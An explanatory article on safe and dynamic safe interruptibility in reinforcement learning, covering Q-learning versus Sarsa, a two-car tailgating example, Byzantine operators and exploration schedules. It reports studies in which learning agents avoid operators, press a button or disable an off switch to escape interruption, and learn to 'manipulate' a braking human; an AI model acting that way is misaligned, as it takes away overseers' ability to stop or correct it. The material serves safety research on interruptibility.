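# Dynamic safe interruptibility in decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning

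## Background: learning by reward, several learners, and interruptions

Dynamic safe interruptibility is a property of groups of learning programs that share an environment and that human operators sometimes override. In a group with this property, what a program learns from any single step does not depend on how reliably the programs respond to overrides. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea as a multi-agent counterpart to the single-learner definition in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Newspapers covered the earlier work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi and colleagues call that description misleading, because installing a kill switch is easy and the hard part is the training. A program that learns from rewards, and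 loses reward whenever someone stops it, may learn to avoid being stopped. With several learners, the problem can spread from one to another. For example, a car may learn to tailgate because the driver ahead never brakes when another car is close behind.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent or learner, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns the next state and a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training aims to find a policy that maximizes reward in the long run.

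The usual definition of reward "in the long run" discounts later rewards. A reward that arrives n steps from now counts for γⁿ times its size, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 2 for γ = 0.5.

Many algorithms work by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action there. In the simplest case the agent keeps these estimates in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Q-learning, the algorithm on which most of the theory of interruptions rests, corrects one entry of the table after every step. Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The new entry is

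Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, ·)]

where "max Q(s′, ·)" is the largest entry in the row for s′ and α, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves towards the number in brackets.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example on a corridor of three cells, where the only reward is 1 for leaving at the bottom. The table starts at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 1, so each update sets an entry equal to its target. In the first run the agent happens to leave at the bottom, and the entry for "down" in the third cell becomes 1. In the second run it steps down from the second cell to the third. That step earns no reward, but the best entry in the third cell is now 1, so the entry for "down" in the second cell becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third run the first cell's entry becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of the exit moves back up the corridor one cell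 per run. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update in the second cell would have given 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Smaller learning rates slow learning, but they average out random variation in environments where the same action does not always give the same reward.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value might never discover a better one. The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q-value. Q-learning's table converges to the true values of the best possible policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Interruptions can violate the first condition, infinite exploration, more easily than the second.

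That guarantee does not require the agent to choose good actions while it learns. The max in the update assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, even if it actually takes a different one. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another. As Murphy notes, the data can even come from old logs or from a different system.

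Sarsa lacks this freedom because it replaces the max with the entry for a′, the action the agent actually takes in s′, so that the target becomes r + γ × Q(s′, a′). (The name lists the data in one update: state, action, reward, state, action.) Sarsa is an on-policy method, which learns the value of the policy the agent is following, random moves included. The standard illustration, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats, is a cliff where the shortest route runs along the edge. An ε-greedy agent on that route sometimes falls off. Q-learning still rates the route as the best one, because its values are those of a policy without random moves. Sarsa with a fixed ε gives the edge lower values because it takes the falls into account. The two methods converge to the same values only if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough that exploration never stops.

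### Several learners in one environment

The convergence results above assume that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. When there are several agents, they also depend on what the other agents do. The usual model for this is a Markov game, which consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a rule that gives the next state, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At every step, all the agents observe the full state and act simultaneously. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the current state and the joint action, which is the list of all the agents' actions. The agents' rewards may coincide, as in a team, or conflict.

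In such a game, a joint-action learner keeps a table with a Q-value for every joint action in every state, so it has to observe what all the other agents did. An independent learner keeps Q-values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. For example, if two robots are in front of a heavy crate and each can lift or wait, the joint-action learner's table has four entries for that state (both lift, only the first lifts, only the second lifts, neither lifts), while an independent learner's table has two.

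If the reward is 1 when both robots lift the crate and 0 otherwise, and we ignore later rewards, the joint-action learner's entry for "both lift" goes to 1 and its other entries stay at 0. These values are correct however often the partner lifts. The independent learner has to combine all the outcomes of lifting into a single entry. If its partner lifts 70% of the times that it does, the entry stays around 0.7. If the partner's rate drops to 20%, the entry falls to 0.2, even though the crate has not changed. The difference looks like chance to the independent learner.

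Independent learners are nonetheless common, mainly because the size of a joint table grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five agents and four actions each, a joint table needs 4⁵ = 1,024 entries per state, while an independent learner's table needs four. Sometimes agents also cannot observe each other's actions. No general theorem guarantees that independent learners will settle on good behaviour, but El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that they often do in practice.

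### The parts of an interruption

An interruption is a step in which the operator imposes a policy on the agent in place of its own. Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption scheme by its initiation function, interruption policy and response probability.

The initiation function, I, determines when there is a call to interrupt. In the version of El Mhamdi and colleagues its input is the state of a stop button, and its value is 1 when the button is down and 0 when it is up. The original version also allows automatic triggers, such as a sensor that detects a robot at the edge of a cliff. The interruption policy is the behaviour the agent switches to: braking, say, or stepping back from the edge. The behaviour it would otherwise have followed is its base policy. The response probability, θ, is the probability that the agent really does switch once the call has come. Together they give the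 chance that the agent takes action a:

θ × I × (chance of a under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (chance of a under the base policy)

Suppose a car's base policy brakes with probability 0.2 in some state, its interruption policy always brakes, and θ is 0.9. With the button down, the car brakes with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. With the button up, I is 0, so the probability is 0.2.

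The parameter θ is the probability that the agent responds when the operator presses the button, not the probability that the operator presses it, as Orseau and Armstrong clarify in a remark. It is a property of the agent, not of the environment, and the designer sets it. An operator who presses ten times an hour and one who presses once a month may be supervising agents with the same θ. The operator's habits are represented by the initiation function and the observations it takes as input.

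During training, the agent must sometimes ignore the button, because an agent that always obeyed in some state would never try other actions there and could not learn what they are worth. So θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training, slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. After training, the agent no longer needs to explore, so θ can be set to 1. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, which applies the same scheme to drones that a remote pilot can override in flight. They also add a function for when control returns to the drone, because they are concerned with how well it flies after the override ends.

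### A robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong's paper opens with the example of a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying has the larger reward because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human has to shut it down and carry it back inside, so it gets no reward.

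Ignoring the walk to the door, carrying earns a reward of 1 per job and sorting earns 0.6, so carrying is better without shutdowns. With shutdowns, an outdoor job earns only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so sorting is better. A robot that learns from this experience will stay indoors even on dry days if it cannot tell in advance when a shutdown is coming. The designers did not want this. They chose the rewards correctly and meant the shutdowns to protect the robot, not to lower its estimate of the value of carrying boxes.

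Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the robot treating the human's intervention as part of the task. They first model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, leaving the environment unchanged, so that stopping looks to the agent like its own choice. The agent also needs a learning rule that does not lower the estimated value of a situation because it led to a forced choice.

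To meet their definition of safe interruptibility, such a rule must ensure that the agent's base policy tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, however often operators have interrupted it in the past. This must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some schedule on which θ rises to 1. The definition compares the learned policy with the best one from the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches, because some environments allow mistakes that cannot be undone, and it would be unfair to judge the agent against a history it never had. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, presented the definition as a formal version of one part of corrigibility, the broader idea of an agent that helps its operators to correct or replace it.

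The definition concerns only the base policy. A safely interruptible agent still stops when the button works, but it does not take the button into account when it plans.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

An agent that maximizes its reward given the interruptions does not meet this standard. Orseau and Armstrong show this with a two-state example where γ = 0.5. In the home state, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps it there. In the other state, a also gives 1, but the operator may interrupt and force b, which gives 0.

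Without interruptions the best policy is always a, worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the operator calls for an interruption on every visit to the other state, with θ at 0.5 or more, the same policy is worth less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75. The first reward is safe, the second comes at most half the time, and the last term overestimates the rest by assuming full reward from then on. Staying at home with b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and gives the operator no chance to interrupt, so an agent that maximises reward will avoid the operator. Safe interruptibility requires the agent to keep choosing a and accept the lower reward.

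Q-learning produces such an agent. When the operator forces b in the other state, the algorithm updates the entry for b there, and that entry correctly records a poor action. The entry for a in the home state depends on the largest entry in the other state, which is still the one for a. The home entry for a therefore converges to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, against 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, and the agent's base policy still chooses a. As long as the agent never stops exploring, the interruptions change how often the algorithm updates each entry, but not the value the entry converges to.

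Sarsa's target uses the agent's next action, which after an interruption is the forced one. Each time the agent goes from home to the other state and the operator forces b there, Sarsa lowers the entry for a at home because the forced b has a low value. That entry falls below 1.75 while the entry for b at home settles at 1.8, so the agent learns to stay at home. Sarsa always learns the value of the policy the agent is following, and here that policy includes the operator's interventions.

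A one-line change fixes this. The algorithm draws the next action used in the update from the base policy, whether or not the agent goes on to take that action. The operator can still force b, and the agent still executes it, but the entry for a at home now moves towards a target computed from what the agent would have done on its own, so the target no longer depends on θ. Orseau and Armstrong call the result Safe-Sarsa and prove that, given enough exploration, it is safely interruptible too. They leave open whether every algorithm can be fixed this easily, and mention policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, as a doubtful case.

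Experiments with neural networks in place of tables fit the theory. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid in which the way to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there until the run ends. A button, reachable by a detour, disables the interruptions. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to take the detour and press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow's result depended on crediting each outcome to the action the agent executed, not the one it had proposed, which required a change to the code. Without that change, the algorithm would have counted the operator's interruption against a good move.

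How interruptions affect learning depends on which action the update uses to value the next state, which the labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" don't fully capture. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the Q-learning result to any mechanism that replaces an agent's chosen actions, and compared two versions of Sarsa. The version that evaluates the next state with the executed action learned to disable the off switch. The version that draws the next action from the agent's own policy, the same repair as in Safe-Sarsa, left the switch alone, as Q-learning did. Langlois and Everitt count both versions as on-policy, but the second could equally be called off-policy, since it learns the value of the base policy while the agent follows the interrupted one.

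The same experiments show a drawback of this indifference. In another grid, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small immediate reward, after which many of its moves are random. The agents using Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa drank it, while the agent using the version of Sarsa that had disabled the off switch avoided it. An algorithm that disregards replaced actions does so whether an operator replaced them or the agent caused the replacement by damaging itself.

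Off-policy learning protects a single agent from its own interruptions because they change only which action it takes. When the operator replaces the agent's action with another, the reward and next state are the same as if the agent had chosen that action itself.

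## Two cars on a narrow road: how one passenger's braking changes what the other car learns

Interrupting one agent can change the rewards another agent gets for its own actions. *Can AIs Learn to Avoid Human Interruption?* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), a version of their paper on dynamic safe interruptibility, illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars keep learning as they drive. They earn reward for quick progress and lose some for speeding or driving too close to the vehicle in front. Without interruptions, they can learn to drive fast with a large gap between them.

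Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never does this when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob never takes over. Bob's car therefore loses time only when it keeps its distance, so it learns to follow closely despite the small penalty.

Adam can still take control of his car, and his brakes still work. But if there is snow on the road and his car is going too fast for the next bend, he can't brake without risking a crash from behind. Interruptions are meant to let people handle situations the designers left out of the model, and Adam can no longer do that safely because of what the other car learned.

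### The example in numbers

Suppose the state includes the gap between the cars, which is either "back" or "close", and at each step Bob's car chooses the gap for the next step. A step of fast driving earns a reward of 1, a step of slow driving earns 0.2, and following closely reduces the reward by 0.3. If Adam never brakes, Bob's car earns 1 per step when it keeps back and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when it follows closely, so keeping back is better.

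Now let Adam brake in a share p of the steps in which Bob's car keeps back. Keeping back then earns, on average,

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p

Following closely still earns 0.7, because Adam doesn't brake in that case. Keeping back earns 1 − 0.8p, so following closely becomes the better choice when p is above 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. At p = 0.5, for example, keeping back earns 0.6.

The change in what Bob's car learns depends on Adam cautiously adjusting his braking to the gap. If he braked in half of all steps regardless of the gap, following closely would earn 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3 and keeping back would earn 0.6. Both values would be lower than without braking, but Bob's car would still learn to keep back.

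The result also depends on θ, the probability that Adam's car responds when he calls for an interruption. Suppose Adam wants to brake in 60% of the steps in which Bob's car keeps back, and his car would never brake in those steps on its own. With θ at 0.5, the car brakes in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of them, and keeping back earns 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. With θ at 0.9, it brakes in 54% of them, and keeping back earns 1 − 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.568. Bob's car keeps its distance in the first case and tailgates in the second, although only θ differs. Because designers raise θ towards 1 during training, Bob's car could start tailgating after the cars have driven well for a long time.

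Once Bob's car has the habit of following closely, further experience tends to reinforce it. The car still drops back now and then to explore, but Adam takes the opportunity to brake, so its estimate of the value of keeping back stays low. Meanwhile, interruptions become rare, and someone who only counted them might conclude that the cars had improved.

El Mhamdi and colleagues write that the cars have found a way to manipulate Adam. Bob's car can do this without a model of Adam or any goal concerning him, because it needs only two averages, one higher than the other.

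### Why off-policy learning does not help

Bob's car could use Q-learning, which is safely interruptible for a single agent, and still learn to tailgate. In the two-state example of Orseau and Armstrong, the poor reward for the forced action went into that action's own entry. Bob's car is an independent learner, so it has entries only for its own actions and none for "Adam brakes". The 0.2 it gets when Adam brakes therefore goes into the same entry as the 1 it gets when he doesn't.

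With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, staying close forever is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. When Bob's car is back, it earns 0.6 on average in the current step and can then close up, so the best entry for "back" is 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9. Without any braking, the best entry for "back" would be 10 and the best for "close" would be 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7. The max in the Q-learning update excludes the forced or random moves of Bob's car, but not the effect of Adam's braking, because the car has already received the 0.2 by the time of the update and the algorithm averages it with the other rewards.

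Langlois and Everitt formally model a learning problem with a rule for the next state, a rule for the reward, and a third rule that turns the agent's policy into the action it executes. The solution that Q-learning converges to does not depend on the third rule. When Adam brakes, he changes that rule for his own car, so his braking does not affect the solution his car's Q-learning converges to. For Bob's car, the same braking changes the rewards and next states, which Q-learning is designed to learn about.

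The textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general formula in which an independent Q-learner's values are averages over the joint actions that occurred in training, weighted by how often each accompanied the learner's own action. In the two-car example, the weights are 1 − p and p. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so Bob's car correctly learns that following closely earns more at p = 0.5 on a road with Adam on it.

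El Mhamdi and colleagues want agents to learn how the environment works independently of the operator's pattern of interruptions. They conclude that giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm is not enough.

Bob's car should not ignore changes in the traffic ahead, because agents that learn together have to keep adapting to each other. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), a survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the other should play paper, but only until the first player changes its strategy. Similarly, if Adam's car learns to drive more slowly on a bad stretch of road, Bob's car should learn to expect that. Bob's car should not learn from Adam's interruptions, but the rewards and states it observes can be identical in the two cases.

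Real controllers have similar inputs. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Trajectory Data* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes trained cruise controllers that observe the speed and distance of the vehicle in front, along with traffic conditions further down the road. Such a controller can't tell from these inputs whether a person or a program slowed the vehicle ahead. If Bob's car removed from its data the steps in which Adam braked, keeping back would be worth 1 per step again, but the car would first need to know which steps those were.

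### An operator who brakes to teach bad habits

El Mhamdi and colleagues also consider a malicious Adam, who brakes to teach Bob's car to drive dangerously. Bob's car receives the same rewards whether Adam brakes out of fear or malice, so they argue that the same remedy works in both cases. They claim that safe interruptibility, as they define it, makes learning systems resilient to "Byzantine" operators. The term comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine component may behave in any way, including the most harmful.

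Whether a malicious Adam can teach Bob's car to tailgate depends on the rewards. With a penalty of 0.3 for following closely, he has to brake in more than 37.5% of the steps in which Bob's car keeps back. With a penalty of 0.5, he has to brake in more than 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of them. With a penalty of 0.9, he cannot succeed, because following closely earns only 0.1, while keeping back earns 0.2 even if he brakes every time. Designers could therefore protect Bob's car with a large enough penalty, but they would be choosing it to counter Adam rather than to reflect how bad tailgating is.

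*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of attack in general. The attacker controls one agent during training and tries to make a second agent adopt a particular policy, while changing the first agent's normal behaviour as little as possible. In the simplest example, the first agent picks one of two actions. The second agent earns 1 for matching it, 0 for picking the other action, and a fixed reward r for sitting out. To get the second agent to sit out, the attacker's most effective strategy is to have the first agent pick each action with equal probability. Either guess then earns 0.5 on average, so the attack works only if r is above 0.5.

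An attacker who could change the second agent's rewards without limit would always succeed, but one who works only through another agent's behaviour may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of notoriously hard problems. Designers therefore have no quick general test for whether a malicious Adam could succeed, which makes a guarantee that holds for every operator more attractive.

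El Mhamdi and colleagues can make their claim about Byzantine operators because their definition must hold for every initiation function and interruption policy, whatever the operator's motives or competence. But the claim depends on several assumptions about what the operator can do and what the agents can observe.

The model covers operators who override actions, but not anyone who tampers with the rewards, the sensors or the learning algorithm. An interruption must also reach an agent before it chooses its action, and θ must leave room for exploration. Even if Adam interrupts constantly, his car must therefore sometimes ignore him during training, which is a lot to ask on a public road. The proof would not apply to a car that obeyed him every time from the start.

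The proofs also assume that the number of states is finite and that the agents observe them fully. Bob's car must either see the actions of all the other agents and keep separate values for them, or receive a signal after each step indicating whether anyone was interrupted. A reviewer of the conference paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out that cars of different brands might not exchange this information unless a general standard required it. If the signal comes from Adam's car, he could also switch it off maliciously, and Bob's car would then treat his braking as ordinary traffic.

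Even when all these conditions hold, the protection covers only what the cars learn. A malicious Adam can still cause a crash by braking hard.

### What the authors said about practical use

EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne where the researchers worked, publicized the paper just before they presented it in December 2017. In the university's news release, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, Brouet (2017) called the work a major contribution to self-driving cars and drones that can operate safely in numbers. El Mhamdi said the method adds "forgetting" mechanisms that delete parts of a machine's memory, and compared it to the memory-erasing flash device in *Men in Black*. Maurer said it would work with AI systems of any complexity, any number of robots and any type of interruption, and that they could use it with the Terminator.

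Maurer's statement goes well beyond the proofs, which cover agents that keep their values in tables. Another conference reviewer called this a very limited setting, said that the paper did not illustrate its practical implications, and asked for at least some synthetic experiments. Guerraoui's remark in the release that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention" is also too strong, since the paper cites Q-learning as a single-agent algorithm that does not learn to avoid it.

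The release also describes the two cars differently from the paper. In Hendrikx's version, the second car eventually gets confused about when to brake, and may stay too close or drive too slowly. In the paper, the problem arises because the second car has correctly learned when Adam brakes. A better learning algorithm might fix the confusion Hendrikx describes, but in the paper's version it would only make Bob's car learn sooner that tailgating works to its advantage.

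EcoCloud's *Dynamic safe interruptibility a breakthrough in AI* (2017), a note from an EPFL research centre, predicted that the results would have a major impact on autonomous cars and drones and make mass production easier. It also attributed the forgetting mechanism to joint-action learners, but in the paper, the independent learners are the ones that need it.

El Mhamdi told Brouet that the system works well when mistakes have minor consequences, but that for safety reasons it couldn't be used without human supervision in the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion. He suggested simulating the buses and the town, training the algorithm there, and then installing the trained version in a real vehicle with a low exploration rate. This makes sense because exploration means trying actions that may be bad, and nobody gets hurt in a simulation. But the simulation then has to include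 people like Adam if the method is to keep the cars from learning the wrong thing from them.

The release described autonomous machines that use reinforcement learning as uncommon, but there have been large trials since. In November 2022, researchers put learned controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes this as the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed…*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a traffic simulator, then used them to set speed limits at 67 points along 17 miles of the same highway. The system made about 35 million decisions in its first six months.

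A car trained in simulation can still depend on how others drive. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving policies trained entirely in simulation, without human driving data, for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia. The simulated cars learned by driving among one another. They drove through intersections without collisions in the paper's test scenarios, but they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, much as Bob's car relies on Adam not to brake.

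## The definition and the exploration it requires

Nobody interrupts Bob's car, and with Q-learning it learns the best policy for the road it drives on. The 2016 definition of safe interruptibility, applied to that car alone, is therefore satisfied. For this reason, El Mhamdi and colleagues based their definition on what an agent learns from each step rather than what it learns in the end.

### Why optimality is not a usable test

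Orseau and Armstrong compare an agent's base policy with the optimal policy for its environment. With several learners, an agent's optimal policy depends on what the others do. For example, the two robots in front of the heavy crate might each choose between lifting it and sorting small boxes. Lifting earns a robot a reward of 1 if its partner also lifts and 0 otherwise, while sorting always earns 0.6. Lifting is better if the partner lifts 80% of the time, since it then earns 0.8 on average, but sorting is better if the partner lifts only 40% of the time. Because the partner is also learning, how often it lifts keeps changing, and the robot's best policy can change as a result.

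An obvious substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Both robots lifting is one equilibrium and both sorting is another, so we would have to choose which one to test for. A more serious problem is that learning algorithms often reach no equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite work on Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration showing that convergence isn't guaranteed even in simple games without interruptions. An interrupted team that fails to reach an equilibrium might therefore have failed anyway, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of the interruptions.

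### The two conditions

Dynamic safe interruptibility requires interruptions to leave the learning process unchanged. A group of m agents has the property if two conditions hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

1. There is a sequence of response probabilities θ that tends to 1 and still lets every joint action occur infinitely often in every state.
2. For every agent i, every step t, every state s, every action a and every table q,

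P(Qᵢ(t+1) = q | Q₁(t), …, Qₘ(t), s, a, θ) = P(Qᵢ(t+1) = q | Q₁(t), …, Qₘ(t), s, a)

Here Qᵢ(t) is agent i's table of Q-values at step t, and P(… | …) is a conditional probability. The action a matches the entries in the agent's table, so it is the joint action for a joint-action learner and the agent's own action for an independent learner.

The second condition means that, given all the tables, the state and the action, the probabilities for the agent's next table do not depend on θ. Interruptions may still change which states and actions come up, but they must not change what an agent learns from a given state and action.

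Bob's car fails this condition. Suppose its table entry for keeping back is 0.6, its learning rate is 0.1 and it learns only from immediate rewards. After a step in which it keeps back, the new entry is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 if Adam's car drove on, and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 if Adam's car braked. In the earlier example, Adam's car braked in 30% of these steps when θ was 0.5 and in 54% when it was 0.9. The entry therefore rises with probability 0.7 when θ is 0.5 and 0.46 when θ is 0.9, even though the tables, the state and the action of Bob's car are the same in both cases.

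El Mhamdi and colleagues draw three consequences from the definition. First, interruptions don't prevent exploration, which restates the first condition. Second, each agent learns from any experience what it would have learned if nobody could interrupt anyone. Third, the fixed points of the learning rule don't depend on θ. A fixed point is a table that the rule leaves unchanged on average, so learning can settle there. For Bob's car, the fixed point does depend on θ. Its entry for keeping back is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × θ, the average reward that led the car to keep its distance at θ = 0.5 and to tailgate at θ = 0.9.

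Agents that meet the second condition therefore cannot settle on values that would be impossible without interruptions, but they can still settle on different values than they otherwise would have. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions cause some entries to change more often than others, and that this may push the agents towards one of several equilibria. For example, an operator who keeps sending the robots back to their boxes gives them little practice at lifting together. Both may end up sorting, although lifting together is also an equilibrium and earns a higher reward.

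### Neutral learning rules

The response probability θ can affect an update through the formula or through the data. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if its formula does not use θ and the data from a step do not depend on θ, given the state, the joint action and the Q-values.

Q-learning is neutral because its formula doesn't contain θ and its only data are the state, the joint action, and the reward and next state, which the environment alone determines from the first two. Safe-Sarsa is also neutral, but Sarsa isn't, because its data include the next action, which the operator may have forced.

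Q-learning is neutral even in Bob's car. When Adam brakes and Bob's car keeps back, Bob's car earns 0.2 whatever θ is. But neutrality holds the whole joint action fixed, while the second condition of the definition fixes only the action in the agent's own table. These are the same for a joint-action learner and for an agent on its own, so a neutral rule with enough exploration is sufficient for dynamic safe interruptibility. For independent learners, it is sufficient only if they also prune the interrupted steps from their data.

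### Neither definition implies the other

Neither the new definition nor the old one implies the other, and the single-agent case is enough to show this. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, had asked El Mhamdi and colleagues whether either implied the other.

An agent that never updates its table meets the second condition, because its next table is always the same as its current one, whatever θ is. If it explores enough, it meets the first as well. But in Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, if its table happens to favour staying at home, its base policy there is worth 1.8 as exploration fades, while the best policy is worth 2. The gap never closes because the agent never learns, so it isn't safely interruptible in the 2016 sense.

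For the other direction, take Q-learning and add θ/t to the target at step t, so that it becomes

r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) + θ/t

The extra term is never more than 1/t, so it tends to zero. The convergence lemma that Orseau and Armstrong use allows for such an error, so with enough exploration the agent still learns the optimal values and passes the 2016 test. It fails the 2017 test because the second condition must hold at every step, not just in the limit, and the extra term depends on θ. At step 10 with a learning rate of 0.5, for example, the term raises the new entry by 0.5 × 0.2/10 = 0.01 if θ is 0.2, and by 0.5 × 0.8/10 = 0.04 if θ is 0.8.

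*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, 2018), a master's thesis from the same group at EPFL, describes dynamic safe interruptibility as relaxing the criterion of asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's behaviour to become optimal in the long run. The new definition does drop that criterion, but it also prohibits temporary effects of θ that the old definition allowed. When combining several safety properties into a single standard, Åslund rightly lists dynamic safe interruptibility and convergence as separate requirements.

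The agent that never learns shows how much the definition leaves to the choice of algorithm. Dynamic safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from disrupting a learning rule, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is any good. This hardly matters for a single Q-learner, because the convergence proof needs infinite exploration and the right average update, and the two conditions preserve both. For several learners, there is often no such proof. El Mhamdi and colleagues see the definition's independence from convergence proofs as an advantage, because researchers can apply it to learners for which nobody has proved convergence, such as those using neural networks.

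### How an interrupted agent can keep exploring

The first condition requires θ to rise to 1 without ending exploration. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't show how to achieve this because, as Kearns and Singh point out, it assumes that the agent visits every state infinitely often but doesn't specify how.

For a single ε-greedy agent, the hardest case is a state in which the operator calls for an interruption on every visit. To try an action that neither the operator nor its own table favours, the agent has to ignore the call, which happens with probability 1 − θ. It then has to explore, with probability ε, and pick that action out of |A| possible ones. The chance is

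ε × (1 − θ) / |A|

Both ε and 1 − θ shrink as training goes on. Whether the agent still tries the action infinitely often depends on its chance of trying the action at each visit, summed over all visits. If the sum is finite, the agent tries the action only finitely often, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory. If the sum is infinite, an extended version of the lemma that covers learning agents shows that the agent tries the action infinitely often. A chance that falls like 1/n, where n counts the visits to the state, is therefore enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A chance that falls like 1/n² is not enough, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

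Orseau and Armstrong split the permitted decline equally between the two factors. They set ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where the constants c and c′ are greater than 0 and at most 1. The chance is then cc′/(|A| × n), and its sum is infinite.

### A mistake in the schedule for several agents

Theorem 1 of El Mhamdi and colleagues extends this to m agents. It shows that two ways of reducing ε are compatible with interruptions, meaning that ε tends to 0 and exploration continues for some θ that tends to 1. The first is ε = c/n^(1/m), where n is the number of visits, and an example of a suitable θ is 1 − c′/n^(1/m). The second is ε = c/log t, where t counts all steps, and an example of a suitable θ is 1 − c′/log t.

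The sample θ for the first choice is wrong. The proof considers the event that all m agents explore at once and none of them responds to the operator. The chance that this leads to a particular joint action is

εᵐ × (1 − θ)ᵐ / |A|

where |A| is now the number of joint actions. With m-th roots in both places, εᵐ is cᵐ/n and (1 − θ)ᵐ is c′ᵐ/n. The product is (cc′)ᵐ/(|A| × n²), and its sum is finite. The printed proof has n in the denominator where the multiplication gives n². The published conference paper prints the same m-th roots in its statement of the theorem. A quick check also reveals the mistake: for m = 1 the schedule ought to match Orseau and Armstrong's, but it gives c/n, not c/√n.

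A finite lower bound alone doesn't show that exploration fails, because the true chance might be larger. In the two-robot example, however, the chance can be exactly this small. Suppose both robots start out rating sorting higher than lifting, the operator calls both back to sorting on every visit, later rewards are ignored, and c and c′ are 1. Until the robots lift together, lifting earns them nothing, so they keep preferring to sort. Each lifts only if it ignores the call, explores and picks lifting, which has a chance of (1/√n) × (1/√n) × 1/2 = 1/(2n). The chance that both do so on the same visit is 1/(4n²). Over an unlimited number of visits, these chances add up to about 0.41, so the probability that the robots never lift the crate together is at least 59%.

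Replacing the m-th roots with 2m-th roots repairs the schedule:

ε = c/n^(1/(2m)) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/(2m))

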